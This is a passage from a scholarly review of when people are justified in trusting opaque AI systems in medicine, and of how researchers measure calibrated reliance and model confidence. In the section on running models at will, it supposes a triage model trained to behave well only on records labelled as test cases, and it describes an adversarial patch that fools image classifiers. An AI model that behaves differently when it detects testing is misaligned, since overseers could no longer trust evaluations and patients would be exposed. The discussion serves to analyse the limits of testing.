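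The published version of the chapter, *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026), defines the view more strictly. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true or scientifically valid most of the time. For Durán, reliability is a tendency that holds across an appropriate range of cases, so a good track record is only evidence of reliability.

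Durán uses a notorious classifier to show why performance figures are not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people convicted of or wanted for crimes. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because criminality is a social and legal category and the network has no connection to any research on crime.

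This verdict seems to conflict with his definition, since the network appears to have classified most of the photographs correctly. But the two sets of photographs may have differed in ways unrelated to crime, and Durán doubts that the network would score as well on a larger and more varied set. Background knowledge helps people judge whether a good test result will carry over to new cases.

### A COVID-19 drug judged both ways

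In 2020 a team led by Peter Richardson used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers, to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. The system suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Durán asks what justified the team in believing the suggestion was medically sound.

A defender of transparency would point to the system's knowledge graph, which maps links between diseases, genes and drugs. The graph shows that baricitinib inhibits AAK1, a protein linked to the virus's entry into cells. It also shows the drug binding to a second protein connected with infection and blocking two more that carry inflammatory signals. A pharmacologist can follow these links and see the case for baricitinib. According to Durán, the graph also gave the team reasons to rank other drugs, such as erlotinib, lower.

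A computational reliabilist would start with evidence from outside the calculation. The system's search method had already worked well on similar graphs, and its developers had built in established knowledge of genetics, disease and drug action. Favalli and colleagues then examined the suggestion and warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as the one that causes shingles, especially in patients with poor immunity. Richardson's team largely accepted this concern, and Durán reports that further laboratory tests supported the team's belief in the drug.

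Durán then imagines a system that recommends the same drug from data analysis alone, without any built-in biomedical knowledge. He thinks researchers should not take this recommendation at face value, but could come to believe it after testing it in clinical trials and comparing it with what they know about the disease.

Both kinds of evidence helped. The graph gave pharmacologists a reason to test baricitinib, but it could not show that the drug would help patients. The reliabilist account is also incomplete, because Durán's definition of reliability requires a success rate for the drugs BenevolentAI suggests, and he does not give one. His strongest evidence concerns baricitinib itself and would be just as good if a person had suggested the drug.

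### Reliable for which cases, and who decides?

Suppose a triage model is right for 95% of adults and 60% of infants, and a department sees 900 adults and 100 infants in a month. The model is right for 915 of the 1,000 patients, or 91.5%. A nurse treating a sick infant needs the 60% figure, which an overall test would not reveal. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right set of cases the *generality problem*. Hatherley points out that researchers could measure reliability across the whole population, a local community, a protected group or everyone with a certain disease. They might get a different answer each time, with no obvious reason to prefer one.

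Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. He cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments and sold well in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' best judgement. This was a good reason for a Danish hospital not to rely on American results, although disagreement alone does not show who was wrong.

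A system can also reliably answer a different question from the one its users have in mind. Caruana and colleagues studied a model that predicted the risk to patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. Durán says this rating was statistically accurate. However, doctors assumed the model compared patients who received the same care, when care had varied with the patient's background. If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores, it might remove the care that had kept them safe. Testing the model against the same records would not reveal this danger, because the predictions would count as correct. A doctor who could see that asthma lowered the score would at least have a reason to ask why.

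Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, tie the definition to a task by holding that a person is justified in accepting an output as adequate for a task if the system is reliable for that task. Their indicators of reliability include tests at outside sites and separate error rates for relevant subgroups. Separate error rates would expose the problem with infants if infants were counted as a subgroup. The indicators do not determine how finely to divide patients, and very small groups provide little evidence. If a model is right for three of four patients with a rare disease, its true accuracy for that disease could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

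People must also decide how much weight to give each indicator. Durán leaves this to the relevant community and says he has no complete answer for cases where indicators conflict. *Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends this flexibility, arguing that people can add and rank indicators. But two hospitals could then examine the same evidence, weigh it differently and reach opposite conclusions, and the theory would not determine which was right.

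A person can also be justified in trusting a system without being able to tell that she is. Under Durán's definition, a nurse is justified in believing a reliable tool even if she knows nothing about how it was tested. Her trust is still unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it would not fall if the tool got worse. To calibrate her trust, she needs access to the indicators of the tool's reliability, or to someone who has checked them.

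### Overtreatment and randomised trials

Some errors don't show up in a system's record. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that estimates how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, so when a scan is unclear, the model correctly treats their postcode as a sign of more serious disease. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the model still adds it. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have become dangerous.

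These operations can look like successes. If surgeons remove harmless tumours from 40 patients and all 40 recover, the hospital records 40 successful cancer treatments. Nobody sees what would have happened without surgery. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised controlled trials could reveal the overtreatment, and that Durán and Jongsma's indicators could not. Such a trial would randomly select which patients' doctors used the model, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. If patients in the model group had more operations but lived no longer and no better, some of the operations were probably unnecessary.

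Durán and Jongsma do not discuss trials in their reply. They allow new indicators, so they could add trial results to the list, but they would have to concede that a system could satisfy their original indicators and still harm patients. Véliz and colleagues' "only" may be too strong, because a careful comparison of similar hospitals with and without the model could also raise suspicion. A single trial that ended before the factory closed would find nothing wrong, so the hospital would have to repeat it or watch for changes in the local population. Some transparency would also help, because a doctor who learned that the postcode had raised the estimate could ask whether the factory was still open.

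### From believing a result to acting on it

Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a system's reliability justifies doctors in following its recommendations. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, but they weigh the possible harms differently.

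A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let *p* be the probability of infection, *H* the harm of leaving an infection untreated at first, and *C* the harm of giving antibiotics to a baby who doesn't need them. If these are the only harms that matter, a doctor should treat when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

A doctor who thinks *H* is nine times as bad as *C* should treat whenever the risk is above 10%, while one who thinks it is three times as bad should wait until the risk is above 25%. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a risk of 15%, the first doctor should treat and the second should wait, and greater accuracy would not settle their disagreement.

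Véliz and colleagues accept the distinction between belief and action but doubt that medical software separates the two. A diagnostic system may contain assumptions about what counts as a normal body, and a system that recommends a course of chemotherapy may contain assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. If the system is opaque, the patient and her doctor may be unable to find these assumptions, so she cannot give properly informed consent.

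In their original article, Durán and Jongsma argue that the danger to patients' autonomy comes from a lack of choice, not from opacity. They recommend that a system rank several suitable treatments, and that it or the doctor supply the risks and side effects of each. This would help a patient who cares more about comfort than survival, but only if she knows that the system ranked the treatments by survival. Developers can tell her this without explaining the network, because they chose what it should optimise. It is harder to tell her about values the model learned from past doctors' decisions, because they may have gone unnoticed.

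### When a doctor and a model disagree

Suppose a specialist recommends one treatment and an opaque model recommends another. She could ask a colleague for reasons but can't ask the model, so it is unclear how far she should change her mind. Hatherley discusses this as the *reconciliation problem*.

Computational reliabilism suggests that a doctor choosing between a model's judgment and a specialist's should defer to whichever is more reliable. Hatherley objects that people often don't know which that is. In 2025 he thought that clear evidence of a system outperforming human experts was rare, which will matter less wherever systems come to clearly outperform doctors. His other point would still apply, because the model may be more reliable across all patients while the specialist is more reliable for patients with one disease, and it may be unclear which comparison is right for the doctor's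 patient.

A model's overall accuracy can also overstate how likely it is to be right when a doctor disagrees with it. Suppose there are two possible treatments, the model picks the right one for 90% of patients and the doctor for 80%, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and the model will be right for 18 of these and the doctor for 8. The doctor would do better to defer than to insist, but the model is right in only 69% of the disagreements, compared with 90% of all cases. Ordering another test or consulting a colleague may be better than accepting either answer. The 69% may not apply if the doctor has relevant information that the model did not receive, such as a symptom the patient mentioned in conversation.

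Ferrario and colleagues treat the doctor and the system as a single process and ask whether that process is reliable. One indicator is *complementarity*, meaning that the two together make fewer or less serious errors than either alone. A hospital could use this to choose between ways of working, for example by comparing doctors who see the model's answer first with doctors who must record their own opinion before seeing it. But as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge, complementarity can only be measured once the right answers are known, so the specialist can't use it to decide what to do about today's disagreement.

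### Is it enough to run the model?

Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, but that being able to run a model at will is both. This is a bolder claim than the reliabilists make. Shen distinguishes four levels of access, which the triage tool can illustrate.

| Level | Access to the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person does not know it exists | A patient whom nobody has told about the tool |
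| 1 | She knows about it but can run it only in limited ways | A nurse who sees results for her own patients |
| 2 | She can run it on any data but cannot see how it works | A developer testing a neural network |
| 3 | She can run it on any data and understand how it works | A developer testing a short points score |

Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen takes trust to concern a contract. A contract specifies the cases that matter, what to measure on them, and what counts as success. A model's trustworthiness is then

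P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Someone with level 2 access can run the model on any cases they choose, and so can gather evidence about any contract. Shen concludes that level 2 is enough without level 3, which adds an understanding of how the model works.

Shen argues that running a model is also necessary, by comparing models with ordinary software. Programmers can trust a very simple program after reading it, but they test complex ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". Medicine likewise requires trials even when theory predicts that a drug will work. Shen accepts that inspection can be enough for simple models, so the claim that running is necessary applies only to more complex ones.

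The claim that level 2 is sufficient depends on the difference between being able to run any test and having run enough of them, which can be large when failures are rare. If a tester runs *n* independent cases typical of real use and finds no failures, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a chemotherapy model recommends a fatal dose for fewer than one patient in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 cases without such an error. She would also need to know which doses would have been fatal, which she cannot learn from running the model. Shen acknowledges that testing can take enormous effort and advises starting with pessimistic assumptions about what a model can do.

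Ordinary cases may never include the input that causes a failure. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. A tester could use ordinary photographs for years without finding this weakness. She also could not test every possible image, because there are 2^10,000 black-and-white images of just 100 by 100 pixels, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Brown and colleagues think the patch works because developers train classifiers to pick out the most striking object in a picture. A tester who knows how a model learned can therefore use that knowledge to decide where to look for weaknesses.

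Rare failures are a problem for computational reliabilism too, because a system that is right most of the time may occasionally kill someone. Humphreys called these *statistically insignificant but serious errors*, and Durán acknowledges the difficulty. But his indicators give some protection that a success rate would not. Software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to overdoses. Durán lists warning signs that would have mattered even while most treatments went well: inadequate testing, cryptic error messages, poorly trained operators and no backup safety mechanism.

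Another difficulty is that a system may behave differently in tests than in use. Shen assumes that a model is deterministic, meaning that the same complete input always produces the same output, so its behavior can differ in a test only if its input differs. For example, a triage model might do well on archived records, where staff have filled in every field, and badly on live records with gaps. A tester can discover this by running the model on copies of live records.

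But suppose a developer had trained the model to behave well whenever a record carried the label the hospital uses for imaginary test patients. Results from labelled records would then be no evidence of how the model handles real ones. The tester could remove the label if she thought of it, but she could not be sure she had removed every sign of a test. Removing every sign would be harder still if the system browsed websites or exchanged messages with people, because she could not reproduce everything it might encounter. An inspector might find a component that was active only during tests, which would be evidence the outputs did not provide, although current interpretability tools may well miss such a component. Running a model at will is therefore enough only if the tester can run enough cases, knows the right answers and can reproduce the conditions of real use.

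### Medicines, experts and accountable people

Doctors used aspirin for many years before anyone understood how it worked. They also rely on electrocardiogram machines that few of them could explain. These examples count against the second premise of the transparency argument, since trials and experience gave doctors good reasons to believe aspirin worked.

Véliz and colleagues point out two differences between aspirin and an algorithm. First, aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. A trial of one version of a triage model may therefore provide little evidence about the next, especially if nobody can explain what the update changed. Second, aspirin's mechanism is a fact of nature, whereas people decide how an algorithm works. They can change it, and others can hold them responsible for their choices.

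Human experts are partly opaque too. Shen notes that people who bet on chess can trust a strong player's results even if they can't follow the player's thinking. A doctor may likewise recognise a disease without being able to say exactly how. Her patients have other protections, because they can ask her questions and she is answerable for her mistakes. Durán and Jongsma think doctors can also be responsible for how they use opaque AI, just as they are for how they use MRI scanners they don't fully understand.

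Koskinen identifies a weakness in this comparison, which is that someone understands the scanner even though the doctor may not. Koskinen's argument concerns science, where researchers constantly depend on work they lack the expertise to check. A biologist who uses a statistician's analysis but can't verify it has to trust the statistician to be honest and careful. Koskinen uses "trust" more narrowly than Lee and See do, applying it only to someone who can take responsibility and could therefore betray us. People can rely on a machine but cannot trust it in this sense.

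Koskinen attributes to most philosophical work on scientific collaboration the view that researchers may use an instrument they don't understand if they can trust someone who understands it and takes responsibility for it. No such person exists for an essentially opaque AI system, because its developers can't fully explain how it reaches its results, and training may have built in value judgements that nobody chose. Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek accurately describe how scientists decide to rely on opaque systems, but objects that their account doesn't address responsibility at all.

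Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and her system could count as one extended agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for both. Some versions of this idea require her to monitor how the system works, which she cannot do if it is essentially opaque. The philosopher Andy Clark's version drops that requirement but leaves her responsible for a process she neither understands nor monitors.

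This argument shows that one common account of why scientists may depend on each other doesn't extend to opaque systems, not that AI-based science produces false results. Asking less of the responsible person might repair the account. The makers of a drug with an unknown mechanism can still answer for how they ran its trials and reported side effects, and a laboratory could likewise answer for how it tested a classifier. Other scientists would then be trusting people again, but only for the conditions the laboratory had tested. Nobody could yet answer for a value judgement that the classifier had absorbed in training and no test had revealed.

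## How researchers measure whether trust is calibrated

Evidence that a system is reliable improves decisions only if users respond to that evidence. To find out whether they do, researchers either ask users how much they trust the system or record what they do with its answers. The choice matters because the same behaviour can look sensible on one measure and reckless on another.

### Questionnaires

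Trust is an attitude, so researchers can measure it with questionnaires. Many later questionnaires build on one by Jian and colleagues, in which people rate 12 statements about matters such as deceit, reliability and integrity. Miller calls what these ratings measure *perceived* trust. People show *demonstrated* trust when they choose to rely on a system and have something to lose if it fails.

Perceived trust only loosely predicts behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

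A questionnaire can also miss a change in behaviour. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, while the others also saw which words had influenced it. People in the second group were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (39% of the time, against 30%), but the two groups' average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7.

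Because a rise in trust is good only if the system deserves it, Miller wants researchers to deliberately vary the system's quality. In one design he recommends, from Huber and colleagues, participants get to know two systems, one of which the researchers know is better. For each of a series of tasks, they then choose which system to use before seeing its answer. If an explanation method works, people who have used it should pick the better system more often. This tests trust in a system as a whole, but not whether people can tell which of a good system's answers are wrong.

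### Agreement rates

To study individual answers, researchers often count how many of a person's final answers match the AI's. Suppose a researcher gives a nurse 100 old patient records and asks her, for each one, whether the hospital admitted the patient. She answers, sees the AI's answer, and answers again. When her first answer matches the AI's, she keeps it.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What the nurse does | Right at the end |
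|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
| Only the nurse | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

Her final answers match the AI's in 90 cases, but in 60 of those she had already given the same answer before seeing the AI's. Schemmer and colleagues criticise measures based only on final answers because they can count this prior agreement as reliance. They add that it matters ethically whether the AI's advice led someone to abandon a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway.

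The *switch fraction* avoids this problem by counting only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The nurse switched to the AI's answer in 30 of 40 such cases, or 75%. For numerical answers, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the advice, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If the nurse estimates a wait of 40 minutes, the AI estimates 60 and she settles on 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. Neither figure measures whether she was right to move.

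### Answer, see advice, answer again

Researchers call the nurse's procedure a *judge-advisor* design. It comes from studies of how people use advice from other people. Because it records an answer from before the advice, researchers can separate good switches from bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues define two measures for this:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where she was wrong and the AI was right.
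- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which she kept her answer, out of those where she was right and the AI was wrong.

The nurse's relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.80, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. Both would be 1 if she always chose correctly. Cases where she and the AI gave the same first answer don't count towards either measure, because they don't show whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

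The two measures do not contribute equally to her accuracy. Here it is

50 + (0.80 × 30) + (0.40 × 10) = 78 cases out of 100

The AI was right in three times as many of their disagreements as she was, so a rise in her relative AI reliance improves her accuracy three times as much as an equal rise in her relative self-reliance. A single combined score can therefore improve while she gets worse at catching the AI's errors. If she switched to the AI's answer every time, her accuracy would rise from 78% to 80%, but her relative self-reliance would fall to zero.

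*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder version of this in practice. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and the results gave no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

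The design also has drawbacks. People who must commit to an answer first may treat the advice differently from a nurse who sees the recommendation as soon as she opens the record. Researchers also need plenty of wrong outputs to measure self-reliance, so they often show people a higher share of errors than the system normally makes. Schemmer and colleagues' model was right 86% of the time, but they chose the 16 reviews each participant judged so that it was wrong on eight. If a participant was initially right on about half of those eight, her relative self-reliance was calculated from about four answers. People may also be less alert in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

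### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

The nurse ended with 78% accuracy. She would have reached 80% by always following the AI, and 90% by choosing correctly every time they disagreed. She followed it in 30 of the 40 disagreements, the same number in which it was right, so her lower accuracy doesn't show that she relied on it too little. She gave up a right answer in six of those 30 cases and kept a wrong one in six of the other ten.

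Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to separate these problems. They define a person's *reliance level* as the probability that she follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare her with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the same pairs of answers. Their method uses four scores:

- *R*₀ is the better of the person's score alone and the AI's score alone.
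- *R* is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- *R*ₘ is the ideal decision-maker's score if she must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- *B* is the real person's score with the AI's help.

They then calculate two losses, each as a share of the most that combining the person and the AI could add:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

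If the ideal decision-maker could always tell who was right, *R* would be 90%. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 30 disagreements, as the nurse did, so *R*ₘ is also 90% and the nurse's reliance loss is zero. Her discrimination loss is (90 − 78)/(90 − 80), or 1.2. She lost more by following the AI in the wrong cases than she could have gained from ideal teamwork, so she finished below the AI alone.

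Two colleagues who judge the same records can reach similar scores in very different ways. One is cautious and follows the AI in only 20 disagreements, but the AI is right in all 20. The other always follows the AI.

| | The nurse | The cautious colleague | The colleague who always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |
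| Final accuracy | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Reliance level | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious colleague would benefit from learning that the AI is right in three-quarters of their disagreements. That figure would not help the nurse, who already follows the AI that often and needs to know which of its answers to doubt.

These figures hold only if the records contain enough information to settle every disagreement. Guo and colleagues avoid this assumption by using an ideal decision-maker who sees only what the real one sees, but knows how often each adviser is right in similar cases and makes the best choice on that basis. Suppose the only useful clue is whether a record has missing vital signs. The AI is right in 27 of the 30 disagreements with complete records, but in only three of the 10 with missing vital signs, where the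 nurse is right in the other seven. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI only when the record is complete, and gets 50 + 27 + 7 = 84 cases right. By this measure, the nurse loses six percentage points through poor discrimination instead of twelve, because nobody could have gained the other six from these records.

If the records held no useful clue, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time. Following it in 30 of 40 disagreements would then be underreliance, even though it was right in 30 of them. So the AI's accuracy alone is not enough to work out the right level of reliance.

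Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

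The ideal score is hard to calculate when every case is different, as with passages of text, because there are no identical cases to show how often the AI is right. Guo and colleagues' main results use an upper limit on that score, calculated as if the ideal decision-maker could have known the recorded answers. This may make people's discrimination look worse than it was. Their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases, which gives a lower limit. Their method covers only choices between two answers, and it doesn't separate misjudging the AI from misjudging oneself. They also acknowledge that a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

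Researchers have also found that the judge-advisor design can alter what it measures. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw it from the start.

### How suspicious to be

Signal detection theory offers another way to separate a person's ability to spot errors from her general willingness to reject advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. For the nurse's disagreements with the AI, the measure of ability is

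*d′* = Φ⁻¹(share of wrong outputs rejected) − Φ⁻¹(share of right outputs rejected)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often scores 0, and someone who rejects 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of right ones scores about 2. The nurse rejected 40% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, which gives about 0.59.

People in real experiments can be just as poor at telling right advice from wrong, but much more reluctant to change their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. People and the AI disagreed at first in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when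 the AI was wrong.

People rejected 80% of the wrong advice but also 66% of the right advice, so the 80% is weak evidence of good error detection. These averages give a *d′* of about 0.43, slightly below the nurse's score. Berger and colleagues conclude that people used the AI's advice too little and could not tell right advice from wrong well enough.

How readily a person should reject advice depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. She should reject an output when her evidence against it is stronger than a threshold:

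threshold = (P(right) / P(wrong)) × (cost of rejecting a right output / cost of following a wrong one)

When the nurse and the AI disagree, the AI is right three times as often as it is wrong. If following a wrong output and rejecting a right one are equally harmful, the threshold is 3, so she should reject an output only on evidence at least three times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If following a wrong output is six times as harmful, the threshold falls to one half, and even fairly weak evidence is enough. On this view, overreliance means having too high a threshold for the stakes.

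Weighting mistakes by harm can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Assume that rejecting a right output causes 1 unit of harm and following a wrong one causes 6. Among the 40 disagreements, the nurse makes 12 mistakes, six of each kind, which cause 6 + 36 = 42 units of harm. Her colleague who always follows the AI makes only ten mistakes, but they cause 60 units because each one is a wrong output followed.

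### What 22 studies measured

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Ten used what they call the *traditional* view, which compares people's final answers with the AI's right and wrong advice. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two measured the AI's *dominance*, meaning whether its influence helped or harmed each decision.

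These differences can make results impossible to compare. The nurse's overreliance could be any of three figures:

- It is 80% if overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that match her final answer (16 of 20).
- It is 60% if it is the share of her right answers that she gave up for wrong advice (6 of 10).
- It is 15% if it is the share of all initial disagreements in which she did so (6 of 40).

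The 80% includes ten cases in which she would have been wrong without the AI, so the 60% is more informative for a researcher who wants to know how much harm the advice did. The 80% still matters to a hospital that expects her to catch the AI's errors, because she replaced only 4 of the 20 wrong outputs with the right answer, a share called error recovery.

Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly online workers, and researchers acknowledged this as a limitation in about half. Seven used simulated AI systems instead of real ones. Most of the experiments measured reliance in one-off decisions, so they provide little evidence about how a nurse's reliance changes over months of using the same tool. Raees and Papangelis counted seven positive results from the interventions, five negative ones and six with no clear effect. Because the experiments differed in their measures, tasks and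 participants, that count is a poor guide to whether a particular intervention would help trained staff.

### When there is no answer key

These measures all need a known right answer, and most need a clear moment when a person accepts or rejects advice. Conversations with language models often have neither. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a user may accept one claim in a reply, reject another, and adopt the model's framing of the question without noticing. They suggest tracking how much of the model's text remains in the user's final version, how the model's influence changes from turn to turn, and whether users check its sources. Researchers can also plant errors and see who catches them.

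For personal advice and other open-ended uses, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its outcome. By their definition, a person over-relies if she relies on the model and doesn't get the result she wanted. This works without an answer key, but it counts bad luck as overreliance. For example, someone who followed sound career advice and then lost her job in a recession would count as having over-relied.

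Benk and Sokol object that many real decisions, which they call *large-world* problems, have no settled goals or options. In *small-world* problems, the options and possible consequences are known. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large-world problems. Benk and Sokol argue that experimenters often turn large-world problems into small-world ones by fixing the options and supplying an answer key. The experiment then leaves out the hardest part of the decision, working out what the problem is.

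They add that an AI system can change its user's goals during a conversation, which also changes the standard for judging its advice. Asking an AI is also only one way to handle uncertainty. The hiker in their example could wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone with more experience. Researchers who measure reliance usually decide in advance that the person will consult the AI.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should judge a decision by the information available when it was made, rather than by how it turned out. If a person sees a weather forecast and takes an umbrella, researchers should ask whether that was the best choice given the forecast and the rule for scoring her. To conclude that people decided badly, an experiment needs a known outcome, a scoring rule that participants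 have been told, and enough information for an ideal decision-maker to work out the best choice. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flaws in people's choices, and only 10 gave participants enough information to support such a claim.

By this standard, the hiker's fall doesn't prove he chose badly. A decision theorist could also add waiting and turning back to his options and include injury in the score. This works if the hiker knows those options exist and knows how much he cares about speed and safety. It doesn't help if he has never thought about shelter, or if the AI has persuaded him to care more about speed.

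Benk and Sokol accept that Guo and colleagues' method works once the decision problem is defined, and they cite Hullman and colleagues' findings as evidence that experiments often leave it undefined. The two sides therefore largely agree about where the existing measures apply, but they disagree about the remaining cases. Hullman and colleagues would let researchers describe what people do in these cases but not call it a mistake. Benk and Sokol find these cases the most interesting. They would judge whether a person framed the decision in a way that fits her goals and chose a suitable strategy, but they don't yet offer a way to measure either.

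## Experiments that show people the system's confidence

A nurse who follows a triage tool about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases, needs some sign of which outputs to doubt. Many systems compute a probability along with each answer, and developers can show it as a percentage, a colour or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Whether this helps depends on how accurate the probability is and what the person can do after seeing it.

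### Where a confidence figure comes from

A *classifier* is a model that sorts cases into categories. It usually computes a score for each category and converts the scores into *class probabilities* that add up to 1. If it gives a skin photograph a probability of 0.85 for "harmless mole" and 0.15 for "melanoma", its confidence in "harmless mole" is 85%.

A language model also computes probabilities, but for the next token. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) turned these probabilities into confidence scores in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

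People without access to token probabilities can ask the model how sure it is. It may reply "80%", but that number is just more generated text. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which such statements were less accurate than the token probabilities. People can also ask the same question many times. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in eight of ten replies and Sydney in two, its confidence in Canberra is 80%. With longer replies, someone has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Agreement also shows only that the model is consistent, since a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it all ten times.

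### How to check the figure

A tester takes cases with known answers, groups them by stated confidence, and counts how many the model got right. Here are invented results for 1,000 cases:

| Average stated confidence | Cases | Right | Share right | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 54 | 54% | 1 |
| 65% | 100 | 62 | 62% | 3 |
| 75% | 200 | 138 | 69% | 6 |
| 85% | 200 | 156 | 78% | 7 |
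| 95% | 400 | 352 | 88% | 7 |

The model is right in 76.2% of cases, but its average confidence is 82%. A common summary is the *expected calibration error*, which averages the gaps and weights each group by its share of the cases:

(0.1 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) + (0.2 × 6) + (0.2 × 7) + (0.4 × 7) = 5.8 percentage points

*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a breast cancer system that passes a case to a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The system keeps cases that a doctor should see if it is overconfident, and takes up the doctor's time with cases it had right if it is underconfident.

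Calibration, like accuracy, can be good overall but poor for a particular group. If 40 of the 400 most confident answers concern infants and the model is right on only 19 of those 40, a nurse who sees "95%" beside an infant's name might do better with no figure.

### Why it can mislead on unfamiliar inputs

Bhatt and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. One is noise, such as frequent false alarms from a clinical test, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. The other is a lack of data about cases like the present one. Class probabilities normally reflect noise but not missing data, so they can be very high for a case unlike anything in the training records.

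Suppose a model trained only on adults estimates the chance of serious illness from the patient's pulse:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.05 × (pulse − 100)))

The formula gives 62% for a pulse of 110 and 88% for a pulse of 140. An adult with a resting pulse of 140 may well be seriously ill, but that rate is normal for a young baby. The formula extends the adult pattern, so its output becomes more extreme as the pulse moves beyond the usual adult range.

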